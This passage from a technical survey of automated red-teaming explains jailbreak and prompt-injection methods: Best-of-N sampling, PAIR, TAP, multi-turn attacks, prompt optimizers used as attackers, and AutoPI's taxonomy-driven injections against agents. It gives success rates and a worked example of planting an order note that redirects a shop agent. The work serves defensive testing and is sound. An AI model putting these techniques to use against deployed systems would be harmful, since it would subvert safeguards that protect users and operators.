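| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. If a model had an independent 3% chance of error on every try, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The real models did better because their errors were concentrated on certain questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions it got right only some of the time.

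Failure on one question was a poor predictor of whether a model would fail the others in the family. Among the 12 best models, most families with any wrong answer had errors on just one of the four questions. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three versions together had only 11 wrong answers. A tester who had used only one of those three would have thought the models had almost solved the task.

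Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of earlier models got it wrong. The set is therefore harder for models than a random sample would be, and the percentages don't measure how often these models fail on easy questions in general. Individual volunteers, working without tools, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

### Best-of-N sampling

The same inconsistency helps an attacker, who needs only one success. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 harmful requests and made random typographic changes to them, such as switching letters between upper and lower case. They sent each changed version to the target model once and had another model judge the reply. They continued until the judge flagged a reply as a failure by the target model, or until they reached 10,000 tries. People then reviewed every flagged reply.

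Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain text. With random changes to the requests, it complied with 41% within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate rose from zero to 50%, and GPT-4o's reached 89%. All of these models are now obsolete, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The experiment is still the standard example of how much a success rate can depend on the number of tries.

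Hughes and colleagues found no pattern to which changes worked. When they resent successful inputs, the text ones worked again only about 30% of the time on average, and the average across text, images and sound was about 20%. A typical variant would succeed even less often, because a search that stops at its first success tends to select variants that work more often than most. Most of the successes therefore came by chance from inputs that usually fail, so a tester would be wrong to report one as a reliable way to break the model.

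Whether a request gets a harmful reply depends partly on the model's random choice of tokens. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models without rewording them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automatic judge scored all the replies, and some of the increase may come from its mistakes, because wrongly marking one reply in 10,000 as harmful is enough to count the request.

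With 500 tries per request, Hughes and colleagues succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests with random changes as without them, depending on the model. On some models, their attack worked almost as well when they minimized the randomness in how replies were sampled, because the changes alone supplied enough variety.

### How success grows with the number of tries

If each try at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $N$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. At least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. Goals differ in difficulty, so the expected success rate over a set of $G$ goals is the average of this quantity:

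$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\Big[1-(1-p_g)^N\Big]$$

In Best-of-N sampling, $p_g$ is the probability that a random variant of goal $g$ produces a harmful reply, so it accounts for randomness in both the variant and the reply.

Suppose half the goals have $p = 0.01$ and the other half $p = 0.0001$. The last column shows what would happen if all goals instead had the average probability, 0.00505:

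| Tries | Goals with p = 0.01 | Goals with p = 0.0001 | ASR@N | If all goals were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 32% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

As the table shows, ASR@1 alone is not enough to calculate ASR@10,000. Two models with the same success rate on one try can have very different rates after 10,000 tries if many goals are very hard to achieve on one of them.

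Testers would like to predict the result of a large test from a small one. Hughes and colleagues found that their results fitted a power law,

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) = a\,N^{-b}$$

in which each tenfold increase in $N$ multiplies the left-hand side by the same factor. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures at 100 and 10,000 tries imply a factor of about 0.53. The same curve would give a success rate of 62% at 1,000 tries and 88% at 100,000. When Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 tries on text and predicted the result at 10,000, they were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points.

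Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, denies that there is a clean power law. His model treats each harmful reply as the crossing of a barrier. One part of the barrier, $\alpha$, belongs to the request, and another part, $\eta$, is drawn afresh for each random variant. The chance of a harmful reply is

$$p = \min\big(1,\; e^{-\alpha-\eta/T}\big)$$

where $T$ is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are. With $\alpha = 3$ and $T = 1$, a variant with $\eta = 2$ succeeds 0.7% of the time and a luckier one with $\eta = 0.5$ succeeds 3% of the time.

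The scaling law depends on how difficulty varies between requests. In Biroli's model, the average barrier of a request follows a bell curve, so extremely hard requests are rare. As a rough rule, $N$ tries break the requests whose barrier is lower than $\ln N$. If the barriers have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the share still unbroken is 58% after 100 tries, 17% after 1,000 and 1.8% after 10,000. The share falls by a factor of 3.4 between 100 and 1,000 tries and by a factor of almost 10 between 1,000 and 10,000, whereas under a power law the two factors would be equal.

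Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to exponential decay. Biroli thinks this may happen only because test sets are finite. The two-part example becomes exactly exponential once the easier goals have all been broken, because only the goals with $p = 0.0001$ remain and the unbroken share is $0.5 \times 0.9999^N$. A larger set would contain still harder goals and delay the change.

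Biroli fitted his model to results from five open language models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, using at most 100 variants per request, and it predicted the results at 10,000 variants well. In most of these experiments he added noise to the embeddings instead of changing the text, though a check with typographic changes supported the same structure. The evidence from Hughes and colleagues also tends to support his model. Their forecasts were consistently too low for the models they broke most often, and GPT-4o's curve bent in the direction Biroli's model predicts. The two laws give similar forecasts one order of magnitude ahead, but further ahead the power law will probably understate what a persistent attacker can achieve.

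Neither law applies unless the attempts differ. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a hundred draws in one of their own tests were a single attempt repeated. They recommend routinely checking for this by dividing the number of distinct responses by $N$.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A developer whose model answers a billion requests a day may care about a failure that occurs once in ten million. Sampling at random until a few such failures turn up is too expensive. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, then correcting for the change. If $p(x)$ is now the probability of input $x$ in ordinary use, and $q(x)$ is its probability in the test, then

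$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure}]\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\text{failure}]$ is 1 if the model fails on $x$ and 0 otherwise. Each failure counts in proportion to how much more or less often it would occur in ordinary use than in the test sample.

Suppose one customer message in 1,000 mentions a gift receipt and one in 1,000 mentions a foreign address, independently of each other. The chatbot misstates the refund policy in a fifth of the messages that mention both, and never otherwise. The true failure rate is $0.001 \times 0.001 \times 0.2$, or one in five million. The tester writes 1,000 messages that each have a 50% chance of mentioning a gift receipt and a 50% chance of mentioning a foreign address. About 250 mention both, and about 50 of those fail. A message with both has a probability of one in a million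 in ordinary use and one in four in the test, so its weight is 0.000004. The estimate is

$$\frac{50 \times 0.000004}{1000} = 0.0000002$$

which is correct, and took 1,000 messages instead of many millions.

The method can also produce badly wrong estimates. Suppose the chatbot very occasionally fails on messages that mention only a gift receipt. Such a message has a weight of about 0.004, so a single failure on one would make the estimate 21 times as large. If no such failure turned up in the 1,000 messages, the estimate would be too low, and the tester could not tell from the data.

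The main difficulty is therefore choosing a good $q$. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared four estimation methods on small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of random tokens, and the rare event was the model predicting a particular token as the most likely next one. To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then picked target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually have found no instance of the event.

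Two of the methods used importance sampling. One raised the probability of tokens that, according to the gradient, favoured the target. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, choosing its steps much as GCG does. The remaining two fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and calculated how often that distribution would produce the target, without having to find an input that produced it. The better of these two split each internal state into two parts and treated the parts as independent, so it could pair every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 observed states into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

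The two importance sampling methods gave the best estimates, followed by the method with artificial states. The simplest method was hardly better than plain sampling. The gradient method did best on the smaller models and the random walk did best on the larger ones, probably because tokens interact more in larger models.

Importance sampling has to find failing inputs, so it is at least as hard as attacking the model. Wu and Hilton illustrate estimating a probability without finding such inputs, using a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from the input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate because the output behaves like a random number.

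Later work weakens the case for importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison and found that importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest events. Wu and Hilton's scoring formula could not handle zeros, so they had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester with a real model would not have.

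Parulekar and Liu's own method is a form of multilevel splitting, which breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. It starts with many internal states and scores each by how close the target token comes to being the top prediction. It keeps the states that score above a cut-off, replaces the others with copies of them, and randomly shifts the copies without letting their scores fall below the cut-off. Then it raises the cut-off and repeats. If the target becomes the top prediction after six rounds that each kept a tenth of the states, the estimated probability is $0.1^6$, or one in a million.

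When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, multilevel splitting was the most accurate method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied for most accurate on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, Wu and Hilton's method with artificial states was better because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophic failure might prefer that bias. Multilevel splitting also relies on an assumed distribution of internal states, and where that assumption was wrong, some estimates were far too low.

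All of these experiments concerned a single token from a small model. Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole replies from models of up to 14 billion parameters. For each request, they drew replies from a copy of the target model whose internal activations they had shifted towards unsafe answers. They then weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered copy. The resulting estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas 500 plain samples would usually contain no failure. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples, which would contain only about one failure at that rate, so the check is rough for the rarest failures.

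Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be far off for another.

Some developers may want a guarantee instead of an estimate. Plain sampling gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but if no failures turn up, the lower bound is zero. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, get a better lower bound by searching through possible replies to a fixed prompt and adding up the exact probabilities of the harmful ones. If the search finds one harmful reply with a probability of 0.0000001 and another with 0.00000003, the true rate must be at least 0.00000013. If the search misses harmful replies, the bound is lower but still valid. The tester needs the model's token probabilities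 and a judge that is right about each reply.

### Forecasting from the worst inputs

Even if a small test produces no failures, its results may show that some will occur later. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of several hundred inputs was to produce a bad output, and how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of inputs. They found that $-\log Q(n)$ follows a power law in $n$, where $Q(n)$ is the probability of a bad output that only one in $n$ inputs exceeds.

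For example, suppose $-\ln Q$ is 10 for the worst input in 100 and 8 for the worst in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies $-\ln Q$ by 0.8, so the forecast is 6.4 for the worst in 10,000 and 5.1 for the worst in 100,000. The four failure probabilities are therefore 0.005%, 0.03%, 0.17% and 0.6%. A developer who tested 1,000 inputs would see almost no failures, but could expect a deployment with 100,000 inputs to include an input that fails about once in 170 replies.

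Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest probabilities in each test set. In one set of experiments, they used 900 inputs to predict the highest probability among 90,000 inputs that asked Anthropic's models for dangerous chemical or biological information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the inputs instead of the ten with the highest probabilities.

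A factor of ten is a wide margin, but without these forecasts there is often no estimate at all for a failure that the test never produced. The forecasts depend on only ten of the inputs in the small test, so they are sensitive to which inputs it happens to include. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but is much lower than the probability of a harmful answer of any kind. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies and searched them for key words, the forecasts were still accurate.

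Like the 3/n bound, the forecasts assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the tested ones. An attacker who adapts each input to the model's last reply breaks this assumption. Jones and colleagues therefore see forecasting as a complement to searching directly for failures. A search can find failures too rare to occur in use, but it can also miss common ones if it doesn't cover the inputs that cause them.

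## Prompt-writing frameworks and language models as attackers

Random variation changes the appearance of a request but seldom its argument. Capitalizing letters, for example, will not turn a plain question about refunds into a complaint from a customer who says a manager has already approved the refund. Testers can write such versions themselves, using prompt-writing frameworks to store the ideas as parts and recombine them, or they can have an attacker model, a language model that writes test inputs, come up with new ones.

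### Tests built from parts

Most frameworks separate the same six things under different names. The table uses the refund chatbot and two widely used free frameworks, Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak:

| Part | In the refund test | In PyRIT | In garak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get the chatbot to say that returns are open for 60 days | Entry in a dataset | Part of the probe |
| Technique | The customer claims to work for the shop | Attack, or a template from a dataset | Probe |
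| Transformation | Translate the message into Spanish | Converter | Buff |
| Target | The shop's chatbot | Target | Generator |
| Judge | A program that looks for a wrong number of days | Scorer | Detector |
| Log | Every message, reply and verdict | Memory | Report and hit log |

Suppose the tester lists 10 false statements to elicit, 12 techniques and 5 transformations, one of which leaves the text unchanged. The framework combines these 27 items into 10 × 12 × 5 = 600 tests. A thirteenth technique would add 50 more.

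Even 600 tests leave gaps. Each test uses a single technique, so none covers a message that needs two at once. Testing all 66 possible pairs of techniques would add 3,300 tests. If nobody listed gift cards among the goals, the grid will probably not reveal that the chatbot promises cash for them. The tester also fixes every message in advance, so a vague answer gets no follow-up question, even when one could have turned it into a false promise.

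The results are not independent either. Each goal has 60 tests, and if results for the same goal have a correlation of 0.1, the 600 tests give about as much information as 87 independent ones under Kaur's correction.

With larger collections, the tester can no longer try every combination. One public dataset has over 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 techniques gathered from the internet. Choosing one request and two techniques gives more than 8 trillion possible instructions for an attacker model. An earlier method, WildTeaming, picked combinations at random. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small neural network that learns from the judge's verdicts which combinations to try.

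In each round, the program picks 500 combinations at random. For each one, the network predicts a score and how uncertain that score is, and the program draws a random number from the resulting bell curve. The combination with the highest number goes to the attacker model. Suppose one combination has a predicted score of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another has 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The second will get the higher number about 31% of the time, so the search keeps testing combinations whose scores are uncertain.

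In 10,000 attempts per model, random choice succeeded 25% of the time against Mistral-7B, 9% against Llama-3-70B and 18% against Llama-3.3-70B. Adaptive choice raised these figures to 57%, 45% and 56%. A more exploratory setting reached only 36%, 16% and 25%, so most of the gain came from concentrating on combinations similar to earlier successes. These percentages are shares of attempts, not shares of goals, so they can't be compared with most success rates in other studies.

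### PyRIT and garak

Microsoft (2024) introduced PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, to automate routine testing and point people to areas that deserve a closer look. In its current documentation, Microsoft describes PyRIT's components as fitting together like Lego bricks. The "attack" component runs a test from start to finish. In the simplest case, it takes a prompt from a dataset, passes it through any converters, sends it to the target and then sends the reply to a scorer.

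Testers can stack converters, for example to rephrase a message, translate it and then put it as text on an image. A scorer, which may use a language model, gives the reply a yes-or-no result, a rating or a category. The memory stores the conversation because an attack over several turns uses earlier messages to build the next one.

A PyRIT target can be something other than a model, such as a storage account. To test indirect prompt injection, PyRIT can write text to the account and then query a model that reads from it. For the shop, the first target might be the database of product reviews and the second the chatbot.

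Microsoft's *PyRIT* page for version 1.2.1 describes three ways to use the toolkit. A command-line scanner runs repeatable assessments, a graphical interface lets people explore a system by hand, and a Python framework lets them build custom tests.

Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) modelled their framework, garak, on Nmap, which finds the devices on a network by sending packets and analysing the responses. Each garak probe looks for one kind of weakness. A program called the harness selects the probes, sends their prompts to the target and passes the replies to the matching detectors.

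One of garak's probes checks whether a model recommends software packages that do not exist. A criminal could publish malicious code under the invented name. The probe sends requests for programming help, and the detector looks up each recommended package in a public repository. Most failures are harder to verify. Other detectors search for tell-tale phrases, which, as Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge, catches only problems somebody has already described. garak therefore also uses trained classifiers, for example to recognise toxic text.

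According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* page, garak now has more than 190 probes. By default, it collects five replies to each prompt and reports the share of replies, not prompts, that failed.

For a first check against known weaknesses, garak is the more natural choice, since it runs all its active probes by default. PyRIT suits a team that wants to build tests around one product. But the difference has narrowed, because PyRIT now has its own scanner, and garak can test whole applications and includes probes that adapt to the target's replies.

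Both still require someone to choose and configure the parts. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an AI agent that takes over this work. Its operator states an objective in ordinary language, and the agent assembles the tests, runs them and writes the report.

### The eight phases of OWASP's manual

Running attacks is only part of a test. The manual that OWASP published in October 2026 divides the whole job into eight phases. NeuralTrust, a security company, describes what the first three involve, and the names of the other five are standard terms in security testing. For the refund chatbot, the phases might look like this:

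1. **Planning.** The team sets its objectives, finds people with the right skills and agrees on rules, such as not touching real customers' orders.
2. **Reconnaissance.** The testers gather information about the chatbot's design and defenses. The way it refuses a request may reveal which family of models it runs on.
3. **Attack surface mapping.** They list every place where outside text can reach the chatbot, including order notes and product reviews, and the safeguards at each one.
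4. **Exploitation.** They try to make the chatbot misstate the policy.
5. **Persistence.** They check whether a failure outlasts the conversation. A chatbot that saves a false return period in a customer's file may repeat it next week.
6. **Impact assessment.** They work out what the failure could cost. A false sentence is less serious if a person must approve every refund.
7. **Reporting.** They record the failure in enough detail for others to reproduce it.
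8. **Remediation.** The shop fixes the problem, and the testers try the attack again.

PyRIT and garak mainly automate the fourth phase and the record-keeping for the seventh. If the testers overlooked the order notes in the third phase, these tools will not detect the omission.

### PAIR: one line of refinement

An attacker model can supply the follow-up that a fixed grid lacks. The simplest standard method is PAIR, which Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs an attacker model, a target and a judge, and works as follows:

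1. **Write.** The tester gives the attacker model a goal, such as getting the chatbot to say that a 45-day-old purchase still qualifies for a refund. The attacker model writes a message.
2. **Send.** The chatbot answers the message in a fresh conversation.
3. **Score.** The judge rates the answer from 1 to 10.
4. **Rewrite.** The attacker model reads its message, the answer and the rating, and writes a new version. The loop continues until the judge finds a failure or the attempts run out.

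In a typical run, the attacker model might first ask directly about the refund and receive the correct policy, which the judge rates 1. Its second message might mention that the parcel arrived late. If the chatbot replies that exceptions are sometimes possible, the judge might rate that reply 4, and the attacker model can ask next about exceptions. Unlike GCG, which can learn only from the loss, an attacker model can use the content of the reply.

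A single line of refinement depends heavily on its first idea. If a story about late parcels doesn't work, the attacker model may use its remaining attempts on variations of that story. Testers can run several lines in parallel, but they waste queries if some lines happen to start with the same idea.

### TAP: a tree with pruning

Mehrotra and colleagues introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) in 2023. It tries several approaches at once. In each round, the attacker model writes several new versions of each message kept from the previous round, and a judge removes any that have drifted from the goal. The target answers the rest, the judge scores the answers, and TAP keeps only the messages with the highest-scoring answers for the next round.

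Suppose the attacker model writes four versions of each message and TAP keeps the best three. The first round has four messages, and if the relevance check removes one, the chatbot receives three. Each later round has twelve messages, and if the check removes three, the chatbot receives nine. Five rounds then take 3 + 4 × 9 = 39 queries, compared with 52 without the check.

The check reduces queries to the target but adds calls to the judge. This tradeoff is worthwhile when the target is slow, expensive or likely to block a suspicious user. The check also removes messages that would get a high rating for the wrong reason, for example because they ask about a different shop's refund policy.

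The title of PAIR's paper gives its main result, jailbreaks "in Twenty Queries". TAP needed roughly 30 queries on average against GPT-4, a leading model in 2023. Neither count includes calls to the attacker model or the judge. Both counts were far lower than GCG's, but they were measured on models that are now obsolete. Recent tests allow hundreds of attempts per goal, and the attacks often still fail. PyRIT and garak both now include TAP as a ready-made component.

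The attacker model's tendencies limit both loops. Zymet and colleagues note that attacker models that search for strategies by trial and error have tended to succeed with a narrow range of them. One such system saved every tactic that worked, but found only a few dozen new ones over many trials.

### Several turns in one conversation

In PAIR and TAP, the attacker model's input includes its earlier attempts, but each message to the target starts a new conversation. Multi-turn methods continue the same conversation, so the target's earlier replies become part of its input.

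For example, the chatbot might first explain that the shop accepts returns within 30 days and that staff sometimes make exceptions. A later question might be about delayed parcels, and another might be a request for a short summary of the customer's options. If the summary leaves out "sometimes", it contains a false promise that none of the three questions would have produced alone.

PyRIT includes Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the goal. GOAT, which garak includes, gives the attacker model a short list of named techniques it can use during the conversation.

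Longer conversations use more queries and make attempts harder to count. Ten conversations of eight messages take 80 queries, so one tester may report 10 attempts and another 80. To reproduce a failure, the tester also needs the entire transcript, and even then a slightly different second reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### Prompt optimizers as attackers

Developers already had software that does much of what PAIR does, but for the opposite purpose. A prompt optimizer improves the instructions that a developer gives a model. The developer supplies sample tasks and a way of scoring the results, and the optimizer searches for the prompt $p$ with the highest average score:

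$$p^{\star} \in \arg\max_{p}\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} s\big(f(p, g)\big)$$

Here $f(p,g)$ is the model's reply to task $g$ with prompt $p$, and $s$ is the score. For ordinary development, the shop would set $s$ to 1 if the reply states the refund policy correctly and 0 if it states it falsely. A tester can use the same search procedure but reverse the score and let the optimizer rewrite the customer's message instead of the chatbot's instructions.

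In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) applied three prompt optimizers to requests from two public collections, HarmfulQA and JailbreakBench. The optimizers came from DSPy, a framework for building programs out of calls to language models. GPT-5.1 rated the danger of each reply from 0 to 1. On Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, the average rating rose from 0.09 to 0.79.

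The rise shows that a model can do well on a fixed list of requests and badly once software starts rewording them. The 0.79 is an average score, not a success rate, and could come from 79 replies rated 1 and 21 rated 0, or from 100 replies all rated 0.79. The optimizers were also trying to raise the same score that measured the result, so part of the increase may come from replies that only look dangerous to GPT-5.1, as happened with GBRT and its classifier. Shamsi and colleagues found the effect especially strong in small open models, so Qwen's result should not be taken as typical of larger ones.

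### AutoPI: working through a taxonomy

PAIR leaves the choice of technique to the attacker model. AutoPI, from November 2026, assigns it one technique at a time from a published list. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, built it to test agents against indirect prompt injection. Its list is a taxonomy called PIAtlas, which sorts injections by the way their text works on the model, whatever the attacker's goal. It has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques:

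| What the class manipulates | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model treats the text as an instruction, and how important it seems | 7 | 26 |
| Where the text appears to come from | 5 | 14 |
| How easy the text is to read, for the model or for a filter | 8 | 29 |
| The reason given for complying, such as authority or urgency | 7 | 32 |
| The situation the model believes it is in, such as a game or a story | 4 | 13 |
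| The form of the reply, such as a required opening | 3 | 18 |

Suppose the shop's agent reads notes that customers attach to orders, and a tester wants to plant a note that makes the agent add a free sticker to the parcel. If the tester has a fixed text, called the seed, AutoPI tries it first. Then the attacker model writes one short note for each of the 132 sub-techniques, using a definition and an example from the taxonomy. The model also receives the material around the note so that it can match the style.

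AutoPI then returns to the notes that failed. A judge reads what the agent did and identifies why the note failed, for example because the agent treated it as ordinary data. The attacker model uses this diagnosis to write up to three new versions of the note with the same sub-technique. With one seed, 132 notes and three revisions of each, the search makes at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts. It normally stops at the first success.

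Damianakis and Psounis tested AutoPI on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, travel, office and messaging tasks. Each of its 949 scenarios pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and a program checks whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. They targeted Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, and used the same model to write and judge AutoPI's attacks.

They also ran three recent rivals. Climbing the Hill uses an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, PIMiner builds a library of strategies in advance, and AutoDojo lets a language model improve its injections during the attack. AutoDojo does not support the hardest group of tasks, so the table gives success rates with and without that group. The costs include any training, in seconds of work by one graphics processor (GPU):

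| Attacker | Preparation | Scenarios broken, all tasks | Without the hardest group | Techniques that worked, of 34 | GPU-seconds per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed | None | 10.4% | 24.6% | 5 | not reported |
| AutoPI, all sub-techniques | None | 42.9% | 73.6% | 31 | 0.6 |
| AutoPI, revising the seed only | None | 68.2% | 86.9% | 20 | 0.6 |
| AutoDojo | None | not run | 62.2% | 21 | 2.9 |
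| PIMiner | About 2 GPU-hours | 57.3% | 81.7% | 22 | 14.5 |
| Climbing the Hill | About 78 GPU-hours | 84.1% | 96.9% | 21 | at least 4.7 |

When success rates were measured, each attacker was allowed roughly as much computation as AutoPI's full search, including training. AutoDojo used about three times its limit and still ranked last among the adaptive attackers. The 78 hours are an estimate based on one of three training stages, because Climbing the Hill does not report the figure.

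AutoPI found working attacks with the widest range of techniques, but its highest success rate came from a version that ignored the taxonomy and revised the seed up to 600 times. The seed was a strong starting point because AgentDojo's creators had written it for these tasks. On IPI Arena, a second benchmark with 41 scenarios, the same seed succeeded in none. Revised versions of it succeeded in 12 scenarios over 529 attempts, and working through the taxonomy succeeded in 14. Testers should probably revise a good seed first and then use the taxonomy, or start with the taxonomy if they have no good seed.

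AutoPI's lead in range, 31 techniques to PIMiner's 22, is also overstated, because AutoPI writes its attacks from the same taxonomy used to measure range. When Damianakis and Psounis compared 98 successful attacks from each, AutoPI's covered an average of 22.9 techniques and PIMiner's 20.4.

AutoPI uses much less GPU time per attempt, but its attempts succeed less often. Climbing the Hill broke 42.6% of the scenarios on its first attempt, about as many as AutoPI's full search did in up to 529 attempts. Excluding training, those first attempts took 1.8 GPU-seconds each, or about half an hour in total, compared with about 51 GPU-hours for the full search. Training an attacker can therefore save GPU time for a tester who will use it on many targets, but for a single test, AutoPI avoids the 78 hours of training.

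Against Claude Haiku 5.5, every attacker mostly failed. AutoPI's full search broke 6 of 97 scenarios, Climbing the Hill and PIMiner broke 5 each, and the fixed seed alone broke 4. *AUTOPI* reports a 20% to 50% advantage over the rivals, but this is a difference of one or two scenarios and could easily be chance.

### Blind spots, refusals and ageing lists

AutoPI used one sub-technique per injection, but a typical injection in an existing collection combines three techniques from two classes. Trying every pair of sub-techniques would take 8,646 notes per scenario, and trying every set of three would take 374,660. Three techniques succeeded for at least one rival but never for AutoPI. Some of them might have worked if AutoPI had tried them, since it stops at its first success.

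A technique can also be on the list without being tested thoroughly. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use one way of disguising where its text came from, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker had evidently not explored that technique enough.

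Attacker models sometimes refuse to help. On IPI Arena, AutoPI's attacker model declined some of the goals, and 24% of the planned first-round notes produced no usable text. Scenarios that AutoPI failed to break received an average of 378 attempts instead of the planned 529.

Such refusals can make a target look more robust than it is. Suppose an attacker model refuses 4 of 10 goals and succeeds on 3 of the other 6. Counting the refusals as failed attacks gives a success rate of 30%, but the target failed on half of the goals the attacker tried. The tester should report refusals separately and test the refused goals with handwritten prompts or another attacker model.

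Refusals also affect models used as judges. Damianakis and Psounis used Claude Opus 5.5 to label the technique in each successful injection, and a safety filter blocked 5.2% of these calls. As a result, they had to exclude 10% of PIMiner's successes on AgentDojo from the count of techniques.

Fixed lists of attacks lose value as models change. Derczynski and colleagues note that companies update models already in use, and that developers can improve a model's score on known attacks without making it safer against new ones. AgentDojo's seed attack succeeded in 30.7% of scenarios with GPT-4o-mini in an earlier study, 10.4% with Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% with Claude Haiku 5.5. The set-ups differed, so these figures are only a rough guide, but an old attack's low success rate is weak evidence that a new one would fail.

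Even attacks that recently succeeded can fail when the system around the model changes. Damianakis and Psounis replayed AutoPI's successful injections on the same model after adding each of three defenses. Across the 351 scenarios that all three supported, only 2.6% to 8.3% worked again. AutoPI did not revise the injections for the defenses, so these figures are lower bounds on what it could achieve. Replaying a framework's saved successes is useful for checking whether an old problem has returned, but a test of a new defense has to include a new search for attacks.

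## Evolutionary search over prompts

PAIR refines one message at a time, and TAP keeps a few of the best messages. An evolutionary search keeps a larger pool of prompts, scores each one, and makes new prompts by changing or combining the better ones. It needs no gradients because it uses only the score of each complete prompt.

### Random search

The simplest method related to evolutionary search keeps a single prompt instead of a pool. The tester makes a random change to the prompt, keeps the change if the score improves, and otherwise returns to the previous version. Best-of-N sampling also uses random changes, but it never builds on the ones that helped.

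Suppose the tester wants the refund chatbot to begin its answer about a 45-day-old purchase with "Yes", and the probability of this is 0.1%. Replacing one word raises it to 0.3%, so the tester keeps the new word. Another replacement lowers it to 0.2%, so the tester undoes it. All three versions almost always produce the same correct answer, so a tester who could see only the finished replies would need thousands from each version to tell 0.1% from 0.3%. A tester who can see the output probabilities needs only one query per version.

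*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) describes a random search over suffix tokens, scored by the log probability that the reply starts with "Sure". Longer suffixes were not better. With 60 tokens, the search could still produce "Sure", but the model often went on to answer an unrelated request. In a comparison of lengths on Gemma-7B, the 60-token run had the lowest success rate, although its log probability for "Sure" was not the lowest.

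In *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025), access to probabilities also substantially raised the success of altered images on every vision-language model that provided them. Targeted attacks on the Qwen and Llama models worked only with this access.

### The genetic algorithm

Random search stalls when no single change improves the score. A genetic algorithm has a whole population of prompts to work with, and each round has four steps:

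1. **Score.** Send every prompt to the target and give it a fitness score, such as the judge's rating of the reply.
2. **Select.** Carry the best few prompts over unchanged. Choose parents for the remaining places, favoring those with higher scores.
3. **Cross over.** Exchange parts between two parents.
4. **Mutate.** Make random changes to some of the offspring.

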